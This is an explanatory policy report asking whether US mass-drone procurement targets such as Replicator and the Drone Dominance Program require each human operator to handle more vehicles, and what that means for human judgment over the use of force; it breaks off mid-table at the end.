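# Whether Replicator and other mass drone targets require more vehicles per operator

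## Why would a target for drones say anything about the people who operate them?

Replicator was a US Department of Defense initiative to field drones and other uncrewed vehicles quickly and in large numbers. On 28 August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, set the goal of fielding "multiple thousands" of cheap, expendable autonomous systems in several domains, including air, land and sea, within 18 to 24 months (The War Zone, 2023). She said China's biggest advantage was mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people, and she wanted the US military to respond with machines that are "small, smart, cheap, and many".

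The goal was a number of machines, and how many people would fly, steer or watch them was still undecided two years later, when, by one former official's account, the department had fielded only hundreds. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, lists as unsettled how many personnel thousands of uncrewed systems might need, what training those personnel would require, and which other military jobs they would be taken from.

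That gap has led to a suspicion that if the number of drones grows and the number of operators does not, each operator will have to handle more drones, and human control over the use of weapons will weaken. Several of the terms in that claim need to be defined before anyone can test it.

### Cheap vehicles, and how much they do for themselves

The Pentagon calls a drone "attritable" if, as The War Zone explained it, it costs little enough for commanders to risk on dangerous missions but can do enough to be worth sending. The Air Force had begun to say "affordable mass" instead, because "attritable" suggests more willingness to lose drones than commanders may have in a real operation. Both terms apply only to the drone. When it goes down, its operator is usually somewhere else, unhurt and free to launch another. One person can therefore use many drones in a week without operating two at once,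 so a large stock of attritable drones is partly a stock of replacements.

"Autonomous" is harder to define because autonomy is a matter of degree. At the low end are remotely operated vehicles, which a person actively controls from elsewhere. In the middle, the vehicle holds its own course, flies between points a person has marked on a map, or homes in on a target a person has picked. At the high end, a person supplies only a goal, and the vehicle works out the route, finds the target and chooses how to strike it.

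Most vehicles in service fall well short of that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, today's drones depend on a continuous link to a human operator, and nobody has fielded one that does the whole job alone. Narrower aids, such as automatic target recognition and navigation assistance, are already routine in Ukraine. In a "swarm," vehicles coordinate with one another without a person steering each one. In 2025 the Congressional Research Service thought swarming would probably need further advances in AI or networking.

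A weapon can have one of these abilities without the others. A drone may fly itself for an hour but be unable to tell a tank from a tractor, while a missile that a soldier aims and fires by hand may guide itself to its target in the last seconds. People call both autonomous, which partly explains why Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means.

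### Counting vehicles and people

Vehicles per operator is the number of uncrewed vehicles that one person controls or supervises at once. It is one for someone flying a single drone by hand and twelve for someone supervising twelve. The number drops below one when a vehicle needs more than one person. CSIS counts three to six people behind one first-person-view drone (a small drone that its pilot flies through an onboard camera) hitting a target, or between a sixth and a third of a vehicle per person.

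Writers on the subject often say "higher operator-to-vehicle ratio" when they mean more vehicles for each person. Literally, the phrase means more people for each vehicle. Six people to one drone is a ratio of 6 to 1, far higher than the 1 to 12 of one person to twelve drones. A newcomer who read the phrase literally would conclude that the Pentagon wanted bigger crews. Vehicles per operator is a clearer measure because a higher number always means more vehicles for each person.

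### Watching twelve drones, deciding on three targets

Suppose one person has twelve drones flying along a road to look for rocket launchers. For most of the hour, the operator supervises the vehicles, checking that each is where it should be, has enough battery and hasn't lost its link. Then the cameras pick up three possible targets. The first is a truck with tubes on its back, alone in an open field. The second sits under netting at the edge of a wood and could be a launcher or a water tanker. The third is certainly a launcher, but its crew has parked it against the wall of a house.

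The person must now make three engagement decisions, each about whether the drones may attack a particular thing. Each decision requires judging what the thing is, who is near it, whether the attack is worth the harm it would do, and whether the rules of engagement allow it.

Software can take over a lot of the supervision. An autopilot can keep the drones apart, send a failing one home, and alert the person only when something goes wrong, so that watching twelve is hardly more work than watching two. But the autopilot doesn't identify what is under the netting. Other software can help by labelling the object or pulling up a better picture, but the person then has to weigh the label too. If the person accepts it without checking, the software has in effect made the decision.

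A made-up example shows how the two tasks interact. Suppose one person operates twelve drones, each of which takes four minutes of watching an hour, and has to decide on three targets in that hour. Watching takes 48 minutes, which leaves four minutes for each decision. If better software eliminates the watching and the person keeps the same twelve drones, each decision can have twenty minutes. But a commander may use the spare time to assign the person 120 drones instead. If those find targets at the same rate, the person has thirty decisions to make in the hour and two minutes for each, half as long as before the software improved.

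If a person has *T* minutes, *N* vehicles, *w* minutes of watching per vehicle and *r* targets per vehicle, the time for each decision is (*T* − *wN*) / *rN*. Software can push *w* towards zero, but the time per decision still shrinks as *N* grows unless *r* falls as well. It might fall, since drones searching the same stretch of road will keep finding the same trucks. The formula also understates the difficulty in battle, because it spreads the decisions evenly over the *T* minutes, and three targets may turn up in the same minute.

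CSIS describes existing crews in which pilots fly the drones and a commander decides whether to engage a target. Automating the flight would reduce the pilots' work, but the commander would still have to make at least as many decisions.

### Where the human judgment comes in

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that judgment does not require manual control, only human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026); a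 draft bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would spell out some of what it requires, including supervision by operators and a means to intervene or stop.

The directive is under revision. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update it. In the January 2023 text, the department classifies weapons by the person's role in targeting, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is.

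The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon selects the targets, and the weapon is meant to attack only those. This arrangement, called "human in the loop", comes closest to having a person approve each strike. Software may still find and track possible targets, time the shot and steer the final approach. The operator may also select a "specific target group" together, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, though not "any tank of this model", so one decision can cover several drones. A person still has to make each decision, which limits how many armed vehicles one person can handle well.

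A person can instead supervise the weapon and have the power to stop it, an arrangement called "human on the loop". The weapon picks its own targets, and the attack goes ahead unless that person intervenes. The department's definition calls for the ability to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but this helps little unless the person notices the mistake in time. In the example of the road and the twelve drones, the person would have to see that the netted object is a water tanker while the drone is already descending.

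A commander can also set limits before launch on the area, the hours and the kinds of target. The weapon then selects and attacks targets without further input, which is called having the "human out of the loop". Under the directive, weapons must finish their engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise break off or get further input from the operator. A person still exercises judgment, but does so early, and a decision made at noon may not suit the road at four o'clock, when a bus has stopped beside the launcher. This arrangement does not cap the number of vehicles per operator, since one set of limits can cover one drone or five hundred.

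An official can therefore promise appropriate human judgment at almost any number of vehicles per operator without contradicting the directive, provided people exercise that judgment earlier. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, and Hicks's examples of what might be in Replicator included sensor pods and ground vehicles for logistics.

A weapon that only attacks targets an operator has selected is exempt from the Department of Defense's senior review. Weapons that choose their own targets need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless they fall under an exception, such as the one for certain defensive uses, or the deputy secretary grants a waiver for urgent need. A programme with a two-year deadline therefore has a reason to leave target selection to operators, which keeps the part of their workload that an autopilot cannot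 reduce.

### The argument, and what "commitment" could mean

The case that a quantity target carries an unstated commitment about staffing runs as follows.

1. The targets call for many vehicles.
2. Trained people are limited, and their number will not grow as fast as the number of vehicles.
3. So each person must take on more vehicles at once.
4. So each engagement gets less human attention.

Inferring more vehicles per operator from a target for drones assumes that many of the drones will operate at once and that the supply of operators will not grow to match. Either assumption may be wrong. In Directive 3000.09, "fielding" includes making a weapon available for operational use, so by that definition five thousand drones in crates, ready for issue, would count as fielded without occupying a single operator. The strain on people depends on how many vehicles are moving at once. An army can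 also train more operators, move soldiers over from other work, or buy drones simple enough that training takes less time, though each of these involves a sacrifice elsewhere.

The inference that more vehicles mean less attention is most plausible for armed drones spread over different areas, where one person both watches them and makes the engagement decisions. It fails for unarmed scouts. It may also fail where several drones attack one target on a single decision, or where one person minds the vehicles and a second, with time to think, makes the engagement decisions.

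On the strongest reading of "commitment", the military can meet the target only by assigning more vehicles to each operator, so whoever adopted the target also committed to that, knowingly or not. Any workable alternative would refute this claim. For example, the services might be able to find enough crews, or the target might only require drones in storage.

On a weaker reading of "require", an army could meet the target without giving each operator more vehicles, but the alternatives would be damaging. Perhaps it would have to take thousands of soldiers from other units, or leave most of its drones idle in the war it bought them for. Judging this takes staffing figures and costs, and the answer can change with the size of the target, because an army that could, with difficulty, find crews for three thousand vehicles might not find them for three hundred thousand.

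The weakest reading is that a quantity target creates an incentive to assign more drones to each operator. Operators take time and money to train, attritable drones are cheap by definition, and a commander with more drones than pilots will want each pilot to run several. This is very likely true of any large drone purchase, so it is of little use to a critic. It leaves open whether the software will be good enough, whether commanders will act on the incentive, and whether they will use the attention saved to run more vehicles or to make better decisions.

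## What did Replicator promise, and what did it field?

*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) is the fullest public account of where Replicator's number came from. Hicks and Sherman helped produce that number, and they describe events from inside the deputy secretary's office, where Aaron Sherman wrote Hicks's speeches and proposed the programme's name. They have an interest in the programme looking good, but they saw the planning first-hand, and many of the details are still secret.

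### Where "multiple thousands" came from

In June 2023 Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's adviser on innovation, suggested that the Pentagon's leaders choose one kind of equipment and deliver a lot of it quickly. She hoped a visible success would change how the whole department bought technology. Hicks chose uncrewed systems. She believed the services had held back on them for decades, and Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters that would direct a war with China, had put them at the top of its list of requests.

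A small team then asked how much the department could deliver in 24 months. For the first twelve months, it looked for suitable systems in the budget that Congress had already funded and in the one it was considering. The department could still include funding for the second twelve in its next budget request. The advice of Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who had argued for years for large numbers of cheap, precise weapons, was especially influential. This work produced the target of "multiple thousands in multiple domains", which reflected both what commanders wanted and what the planners thought factories and budgets could support.

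Before recommending that Hicks go ahead, the team wanted answers to four questions. It asked whether companies could build enough systems that were ready, or nearly so, and make them work together, and whether the department could pay for them within 18 to 24 months. It also asked whether there was a way to oversee the effort that later projects could copy, and what officials should tell Congress, the public and China about it. The team's list did not include whether the services had the people to operate several thousand more vehicles.

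The charter that Hicks issued for the programme's steering group on launch day did not cover personnel either. It required the group to pick a problem that mattered across the services, was being addressed too slowly, needed solving within the five-year planning period and might be solvable with commercial technology.

Hicks also announced the quantity before anyone had chosen the systems. The services nominated candidates that autumn, and she approved the first batch in December 2023. Crew size depends on the vehicle, so any total for operators given at that announcement would have been a guess.

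In the rest of the history, endnotes included, Hicks and Sherman don't give the number of operators, the crew size or the number of vehicles per operator. The most relevant details they give are that the first units had finished training on their new equipment by August 2024, and that the programme depended on operators, engineers and budget specialists learning as they went. They also quote a naval officer who wanted a "Replicator 3" to supply the infrastructure and manpower that large numbers of uncrewed vehicles need.

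This may have an innocent explanation, since Hicks deliberately left the services in charge of their own programmes, and finding crews is their job. *Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025) notes that a service has to adapt its doctrine, organisation, training and personnel, among other things, before new equipment is fully usable. Somebody may have counted crews in a classified plan. Still, by the planners' own account, the Pentagon's leaders committed to a quantity without making it conditional on staffing.

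### Munitions and scouts

Officials have confirmed the names of four of the drones in the first phase, according to the Congressional Research Service, and press reports also list an undersea vehicle.

| System | Maker | What it is | Does it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | AeroVironment | Loitering munition: waits in the air, then dives on a target | No |
| Altius-600 | Anduril | Drone that the Marine Corps received as a loitering munition | Not when used as a munition |
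| Ghost-X | Anduril | Surveillance drone | Yes, unless lost |
| C-100 | Performance Drone Works | Surveillance drone | Yes, unless lost |
| Dive-LD (reported) | Anduril | Undersea vehicle | Yes, unless lost |

Loitering munitions and surveillance drones make different demands on people. If, for illustration, one person operates each drone, a hundred munitions that each loiter for half an hour take fifty hours of operators' time in total. A hundred surveillance drones that each fly four hours a day take four hundred hours every day until they are shot down. But the munitions require up to a hundred engagement decisions, while the surveillance drones attack nothing themselves but find targets that other people must decide whether to attack.

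Radio barely travels through seawater, so once the undersea vehicle submerges, nobody can steer it remotely the way a pilot steers a drone. People plan the dive, launch the vehicle, recover it and study the data it collects.

A stock of three thousand could therefore need few operators or many, depending on the mix, which the department has not published. Like Hicks and Sherman, the Congressional Research Service gives no crew size for any of the five systems.

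The best description of the drones reaching soldiers comes from T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed Replicator's first phase until early summer 2025. At an August 2025 event, recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), he described a brigade commander who had taken over his brigade a year earlier and found it had no modern drones. Replicator supplied Switchblade 600s, Ghost-Xs and C-100s. In exercises the commander found them among his most lethal weapons, and his staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen did not mention whether the brigade had gained soldiers to operate the drones or had moved soldiers from other work.

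A soldier can use any of these drones one at a time, without software that coordinates several. The first deliveries reached troops in May 2024, six months before Hicks announced a second batch of purchases that focused on such software. The department could therefore count drones towards its target without raising vehicles per operator, at least while the numbers were small.

### The money and the secrecy

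In March 2024 Hicks said the first phase would cost about $1 billion over two years, split roughly evenly between them. The Congressional Research Service lists a request to move $300 million from other programmes, a further $200 million in the 2024 budget, and $500 million requested for 2025. Hicks and Sherman say the true 2024 figure was higher than the published one because officials and Congress agreed to acknowledge only an approximate total that did not reveal which systems they were buying. Congress did not pass a regular defense budget for 2025, but a separate spending law in July 2025 included $500 million that seems to have filled the gap.

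The $1 billion gives a rough idea of how many drones "multiple thousands" could have meant. Aditi Kumar, who was second-in-command at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that coordinated Replicator, spoke at the Brookings Institution of American drones costing $150,000 to $200,000 each. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 5,000 and about 6,700 drones if none of it went to boats or software, but some of it did. Kumar wanted prices of $10,000 to $50,000. At $10,000, it would buy 100,000 drones, and who would operate them would be a far more pressing question.

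None of the published money is for people. Hicks and Sherman list what the unusually flexible part of DIU's budget could pay for: research, development, procurement, maintenance and the first purchase of equipment for operations. The list doesn't include pay for extra operators. The services may have had other money for operators, but the billion dollars covers only the machines and the work around them, so the full cost of using them would be higher.

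To deter China, officials made Replicator's aim and deadline public but kept the drones' designs and the plans for using them secret. Within days, Chinese state television broadcast a segment in which a hologram of Hicks stood beside the presenter. DIU had no authority to classify information, so another Pentagon office wrote the rules on what to keep secret, finishing in the spring of 2024. Officials also checked companies' defences against hackers before naming the companies in public.

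By November 2024 more than thirty companies had won contracts, but the department had named only some of them. Haley and colleagues, who interviewed 29 people for their study, could not obtain a full public list of the systems' types, quantities and makers, or of how the forces would use them. Members of Congress complained of similar trouble. The Washington Times (2025) asked the Pentagon for the total value of the contracts and got no reply. Estimating how many operators Replicator needed would first require the number of each type, which is secret.

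### Hundreds by the deadline, perhaps more

The 24-month deadline passed at the end of August 2025. Most accounts put deliveries by then in the "hundreds", but that figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. The Congressional Research Service attributes it to one former official, citing the Brookings Institution event where Allen spoke. Allen was describing deliveries as of his departure, about two months before the deadline. He added that the department had thousands more on contract, still in production, and he counted that as a success.

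DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* also attributes the same rough figure to several current and former officials. Haley and colleagues cite a DIU official who spoke of hundreds of Switchblades in particular, though they also report that DIU still said it was on track in August 2025. When DefenseScoop asked for the current status, a defense official said the administration was ensuring a "successful transition" of proven capabilities to the services, and declined to give numbers.

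Hicks and Sherman write that they don't know whether industry delivered enough by the end of August 2025, or why it fell short if it did. The programme was on track when they left office in January 2025, and they think it may have reached its goal since. To meet the deadline, deliveries had to rise from hundreds to thousands in about two months, and no official has announced that they did. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the programme had fallen short. It most likely missed the deadline, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

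The size of Replicator's shortfall limits what can be learned from it about staffing. Existing units can take on a few hundred drones, many of them single-use munitions, without reorganising. Had five thousand arrived on time, the services would have had to show whether they could find crews for them.

### What people blamed

The Journal put much of the blame on the systems themselves. According to its sources, some were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to build for the department to buy in quantity. Responsible Statecraft, relaying the Journal's findings, adds that some were unfinished or existed only as a concept when officials selected them. DroneXL's *Pentagon AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks* (2025) describes repeated failures in testing. Kumar gave a partial answer at the Brookings Institution, where she said the programme had deliberately mixed proven designs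 with riskier projects from new firms, some of which she expected to succeed only after the two years were up.

The Pentagon's other large problem was finding software that could direct large numbers of drones from different makers in a coordinated attack. Kumar admitted that in August 2023 she had thought mainly about getting more hardware out, and that the real challenge "ended up being on the software side". She thought thousands of machines were not much help to a commander who had to orchestrate them all. She also thought the technology becomes markedly more complex above about thirty systems.

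Her remarks come closest, in Replicator's record, to linking the number of drones to the number of vehicles per operator. The department could deliver thousands of drones without coordinating software, but in her view it could not make good use of them. That is evidence for the weaker reading of "require", in which alternatives exist but are impractical. But this is one former official's judgement, and she was talking about coordinating vehicles, which more people might also do, though less well.

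Other explanations concern money and institutions. Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) points to the lack of a permanent home and steady funding. Haley and colleagues identify four main challenges: moving money between budgets, resistance from the services, maintaining hardware and software, and a shortage of places to test. Hicks and Sherman note in passing that wind and wildfires in southern California had interrupted production at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, but add that it was only one of several suppliers.

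They do not blame a lack of operators, and neither did Allen or Kumar. When asked what would limit the department if Congress wanted fifty Replicators at once, Kumar named leadership, and Allen named leaders' attention and the supply of talented programme managers, who work in the offices that buy the drones.

A few complaints concern the operators more directly. UNN's *US military faces difficulties deploying AI-based weapons* reports that, according to the Journal's sources, the military was struggling to work out how to use some of the systems in the field. Shephard Media's *What's next for the Pentagon after the Replicator programme?* lists better preparation of the troops who operate robotic systems among the tasks still unfinished after two years. At the Brookings Institution, David Berger, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, urged the services to send some new systems to training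 centres before sending them to the front. These complaints are about training and tactics, and they could arise even in an army with plenty of soldiers.

The lack of complaints about crew numbers is weak evidence that the services had enough people, because a crew shortage shows only after the vehicles arrive. Most of these vehicles arrived late or, as far as the public knows, not at all.

### Who has the work now

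In August 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, moved Replicator's second phase, which bought defences against small drones, to a new task force called JIATF 401. In September the Journal reported that the first phase had gone to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new body under Special Operations Command. DAWG had less than two years to deliver, according to WJBC, an American radio station relaying the report.

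According to Defense One, the Pentagon has officially dissolved Replicator. The programme lost its name and its original managers, but the purchases continued. Asked about its status in December 2025, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, quoted the film *Young Frankenstein*: "It's alive." He said that his forces were exercising with it and had made greater strides in recent months, but he gave no count of vehicles or crews.

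The organisation changed again on 30 September 2026, when Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes it as a way to bring the military's drone operations together.

In November 2026 the department reported that a Pentagon office for unmanned systems had supplied more than 25,000 systems that year to Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, at a cost of about $782 million. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) lists more than 24,000 defences against drones, just over 1,300 one-way attack drones, and a little over 100 vessels that travel on or under the water. The total is several times Replicator's goal, but it covers one year's deliveries to one command, so it cannot show whether Replicator met its 2025 deadline.

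The attack drones, at least, have a unit to operate them. Central Command announced in December 2025 that it had deployed the US military's first squadron for one-way attack drones, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026).

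## What larger quantity targets have followed?

About 1,300 attack drones went to Central Command in 2026, and the Pentagon plans to buy far more for the rest of the force. The target for its Drone Dominance Program is more than 200,000 small attack drones by 2027. Replicator's target was "multiple thousands", and if that meant five thousand, the new target is forty times as large.

### How Drone Dominance picks its drones

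The programme grew out of an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2025. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) describes the order, in *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, as a call to buy, integrate and train with cheap, capable drones made in the United States. In December 2025 the department asked companies for proposals. It put the cost at $1 billion over two years, and later at $1.1 billion.

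The department buys through four competitions, roughly six months apart, that it calls Gauntlets. Companies bring their drones to a base, where military operators fly them through set missions such as a long-range strike or a close-quarters assault. Officials publish the scores on a leaderboard and order from the top companies. Companies that miss out can try again in a later round, according to the Department of War's website for the programme. The department hopes the competition will lower the price from $5,000 a drone to about $3,000, while the number it buys per round rises from 30,000 to 150,000.

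The drones seem to be improving. At Gauntlet 1, held at Fort Benning in Georgia in February and March 2026, only 24% managed to fly 10 km. At Gauntlet 2, held at Fort Carson in Colorado that summer, all 11 models that operators tested at long distance reached 15 km (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). In September the department announced the winners, from which it plans to buy about 60,000 drones.

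So far the orders have been for first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies one at a time. Some models take over part of the flight. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* describes a version of one entrant, the Shrike 10 Fiber, that lets the operator mark a target up to a kilometre away. A tracking camera can then guide the drone to the target, even if jamming has cut the link. The pilot still has to choose the target and fly the drone to within a kilometre of it, so this saves perhaps the last minute of work.

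The department describes the whole purchase as "artificial intelligence-enabled". That label would fit either the Shrike's tracking camera or software that let one person direct ten drones.

Officials have also added a round for "bomber" drones and planned to start it in October 2026. In Ukraine, these drones drop their munitions and fly back for more. Unlike a one-way attack drone, a bomber that survives needs a pilot again the next night.

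### Orders, deliveries and two totals

Officials say they ordered 30,000 drones after Gauntlet 1, but the programme's own leaderboard listed fewer. Breaking Defense (2026) counted 20,000 drones from ten companies on the leaderboard in June 2026, with the third-placed company's order missing. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) puts the figure at 22,320 by 25 August.

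The companies had delivered 13,440 of those 22,320 drones, or about 60%. They were supposed to deliver half within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half, but more than five months had passed. Only three of the eleven companies had finished. The department had not yet formally accepted any drones from three suppliers, including the top scorer, Skycutter. Roblin thinks the lack of acceptance could be due to faulty components or just slow paperwork.

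He attributes the delays mainly to a shortage of parts. US law keeps Chinese components out of military drones, and American and allied firms don't yet make enough motors, batteries, chips and sensors to replace them. The programme's officials knew this and wanted large orders to attract new suppliers. In July 2026 the department tightened its rules on American-made parts, which added to the difficulty, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026).

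How far behind the programme is depends on whether "by 2027" means by the start or the end of that year. Deliveries up to late August averaged about 2,500 a month. From then on, companies would have to deliver nearly 12,000 a month to reach 200,000 by the end of 2027, or more than 46,000 a month to reach it by the start, which looks impossible.

Officials have also described the target in different terms. On its website the department "intends to purchase" the drones by 2027, while in its June account it "intends to field" them. Travis Metz, who runs the programme, told Reuters that it would have ordered just under 200,000 by February 2027, but drones can be ordered without anyone to operate them.

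*Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the Army announced a $1 billion initiative to buy about 340,000 small drones for combat units over two years. The sum, period and date all match Drone Dominance, so this is almost certainly the same programme and not a further 340,000 drones.

The two totals may be consistent. If the department has ordered just under 200,000 drones by February and then buys 150,000 in the last round, it ends up close to 340,000. The $1.1 billion budget also fits the larger total better. It works out to about $3,200 per drone, which is within the department's price range. Buying only 200,000 would bring the average to $5,500, more than the department expected to pay at the start. So 200,000 is probably a milestone toward a larger number that officials now mention less often.

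Prices could fall further. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the Marine Corps paid Neros, one of the Gauntlet winners, $17 million for about 8,000 drones, or roughly $2,125 each. At that price, $1.1 billion would buy more than half a million drones.

### The Army's own plans

In a memorandum issued before Drone Dominance existed, Hegseth told the Army to field unmanned systems in every division by the end of 2026 (Department of Defense, 2025). This target is easy to meet because he specified where the drones should go but not how many, so a division could comply with a dozen or a thousand.

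The Army also wants to make drones itself. Judson (2025), in *Army’s big drone ambition runs into the hard part*, describes SkyFoundry, a plan to turn depots and arsenals that once made tank parts and artillery shells into a network of drone factories. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Opens Depots To Drone Part Production To Fill Massive Demand* reports that the Army had opened its depots to the production of drone parts by October 2026. If the factories succeed, they will ease the shortage of parts, and a shortage of drone operators would then become apparent sooner.

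On 1 October 2026 Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, ordered a reorganisation that created an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that he also put a single office in charge of buying the Army's priority autonomous systems. The office's list for the year extends well beyond small attack drones to combat vehicles, resupply boats and machines for breaching obstacles, according to Demarest (2026) in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*.

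Telle's memo, unlike most of these plans, also covers personnel. He told the Army to work out force structure (which units exist, and what people and equipment each has) for autonomous systems in at least six kinds of formation, including aviation, armour and supply. He also opened two drone-related jobs to "all applicable Army units", but did not say how many soldiers would fill them.

### A cheaper replacement for the Reaper

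The Air Force can't afford to lose its MQ-9 Reapers, large long-range drones used for surveillance and strikes that cost $30 million to $50 million each. By 13 August 2026, the United States had lost 45 of them, about a quarter of the fleet, in its war with Iran (Easley, 2026, *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper*, citing *The Washington Post*).

The planned successor is the Massed Modular Aircraft. The Air Force wants at least 180 of them at about $10 million each, not counting sensors and weapons. It originally planned to have 20 working aircraft by fiscal 2031, but after the losses the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, told officials to go faster. Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, who leads the Air Force's modernisation, said it would have to accept a less capable aircraft to lower the price. The Air Force may also buy aircraft with shorter lives and avoid decades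 of costly maintenance.

The plan calls for at least 180 drones, which is a small number to call "massed". If 45 Reapers were a quarter of the Reaper fleet, the whole fleet was about 180, so the minimum purchase would replace the Reapers one for one. The Air Force could in principle retrain its Reaper crews and keep the same number of vehicles per operator. The plan allows a larger purchase, in which case retraining those crews would not be enough to keep that ratio the same.

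Each of these aircraft will need far more of its crew's time than a first-person-view drone does. The solicitation asked for a range of 8,000 nautical miles, although Niemi spoke of a "4,000 miles-type class". At an assumed speed of 200 knots, even 4,000 nautical miles takes 20 hours, so one flight would outlast any crew's shift. A small attack drone is usually expended within half an hour. The Air Force's 180 aircraft could therefore occupy many people around the clock, while the Army's drones, though a thousand times as numerous, might sit in storage for most of the year.

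### What the budget pays for

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $53.6 billion for drones and related work, about fifty times what Hicks expected Replicator's first phase to cost. Oliverio gives the breakdown:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 |
| Contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) | 13.5 |
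| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

Less than a third of the money buys unmanned systems, and more than a quarter pays for defenses against them. The last line, which matters most for staffing, gives 8% of the request to personnel and "institutional systems" combined. Replicator's published budget had nothing for personnel. "Collaborative autonomy" gets slightly more than 8%. That heading presumably covers software that lets vehicles work together with less human direction, but it is broad enough to include much else.

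Oliverio attributes the $53.6 billion to Drone Dominance, although the programme that runs the Gauntlets costs only $1.1 billion. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), a law-firm blog post, attributes about $54 billion to DAWG, the group that inherited Replicator's first phase. DAWG had previously received roughly $226 million. The $53.6 billion and the $54 billion are very likely the same money. The post's total approaches $74 billion when it includes every other budget line for drones and counter-drone systems.

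Congress may not provide all of this money. According to Inside Government Contracts, nearly all of DAWG's new money depends on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. On 14 October 2026 Hegseth said the Pentagon was seeking roughly $50 billion through reconciliation. Oliverio treats that as separate from the $53.6 billion, but cautions that the request does not show whether the two overlap. On present evidence, it would be a mistake to add them and get a total of more than $100 billion.

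At the same event, Hegseth said the department would be dealing with "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions in the years after. He gave no date for the millions, so this is closer to a forecast than a target. Seven weeks earlier, Drone Dominance had received 13,440.

### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth plans to manage all this through the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, which he announced on 30 September 2026. In April he had told a House committee to expect a "sub-unified" command, subordinate to an existing one. By September he wanted a full command under a four-star officer, with some of the powers of a military service. Each service will also set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

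The new command requires legislation and is due to be established by 1 October 2027. Until then, an interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from running DIU, and its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Hegseth named the project after the 1415 battle in which an outnumbered English army beat the French with longbows. The comparison fits poorly on staffing, because each longbow needed its own archer with years of training.

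West and Strasiser set the project's first deadlines in a 30 November memo, which Vincent obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They gave themselves until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics, until the end of the year to confer with Congress about the command's powers, and until 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander. They wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

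Project Agincourt's mission and measure of success don't include a number of operators. The mission is to build and sustain unmanned forces at scale "while winning the cost exchange", meaning that a drone should cost less than what it destroys or what the enemy spends to stop it. The project's leaders will judge success by how quickly a problem in the field gets a solution that works there and can be scaled up, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A cost comparison that includes the price of the drone but not its crew's time will make drones look cheaper than they are, especially when each one needs several people.

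### How the numbers compare abroad

American officials often justify their targets by pointing to foreign production. Metz, an American official, estimated in comments to Reuters that Ukraine would make six to seven million first-person-view attack drones in 2026, or roughly 500,000 a month. At that rate, it would make 200,000 in about twelve days.

The official figure for America's rivals is vaguer. *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, the Department of War memorandum that put one office in charge of the Pentagon's drone programmes, says that adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year. It does not divide the total by country or type or explain its basis, and officials were arguing for faster American purchases when they gave it.

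Even an exact count would not show how many people the drones need, because that depends heavily on the type of drone. The basic Shahed, a long-range one-way attack drone that Russia uses against Ukraine, flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, so a small team can launch many in a night without steering any of them. A Ukrainian or American first-person-view drone needs a pilot until close to the end of its flight.

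### Which plans say who will operate the drones

The American plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Number | Deadline | Unit price | Type | Delivered | Stated crewing plan |
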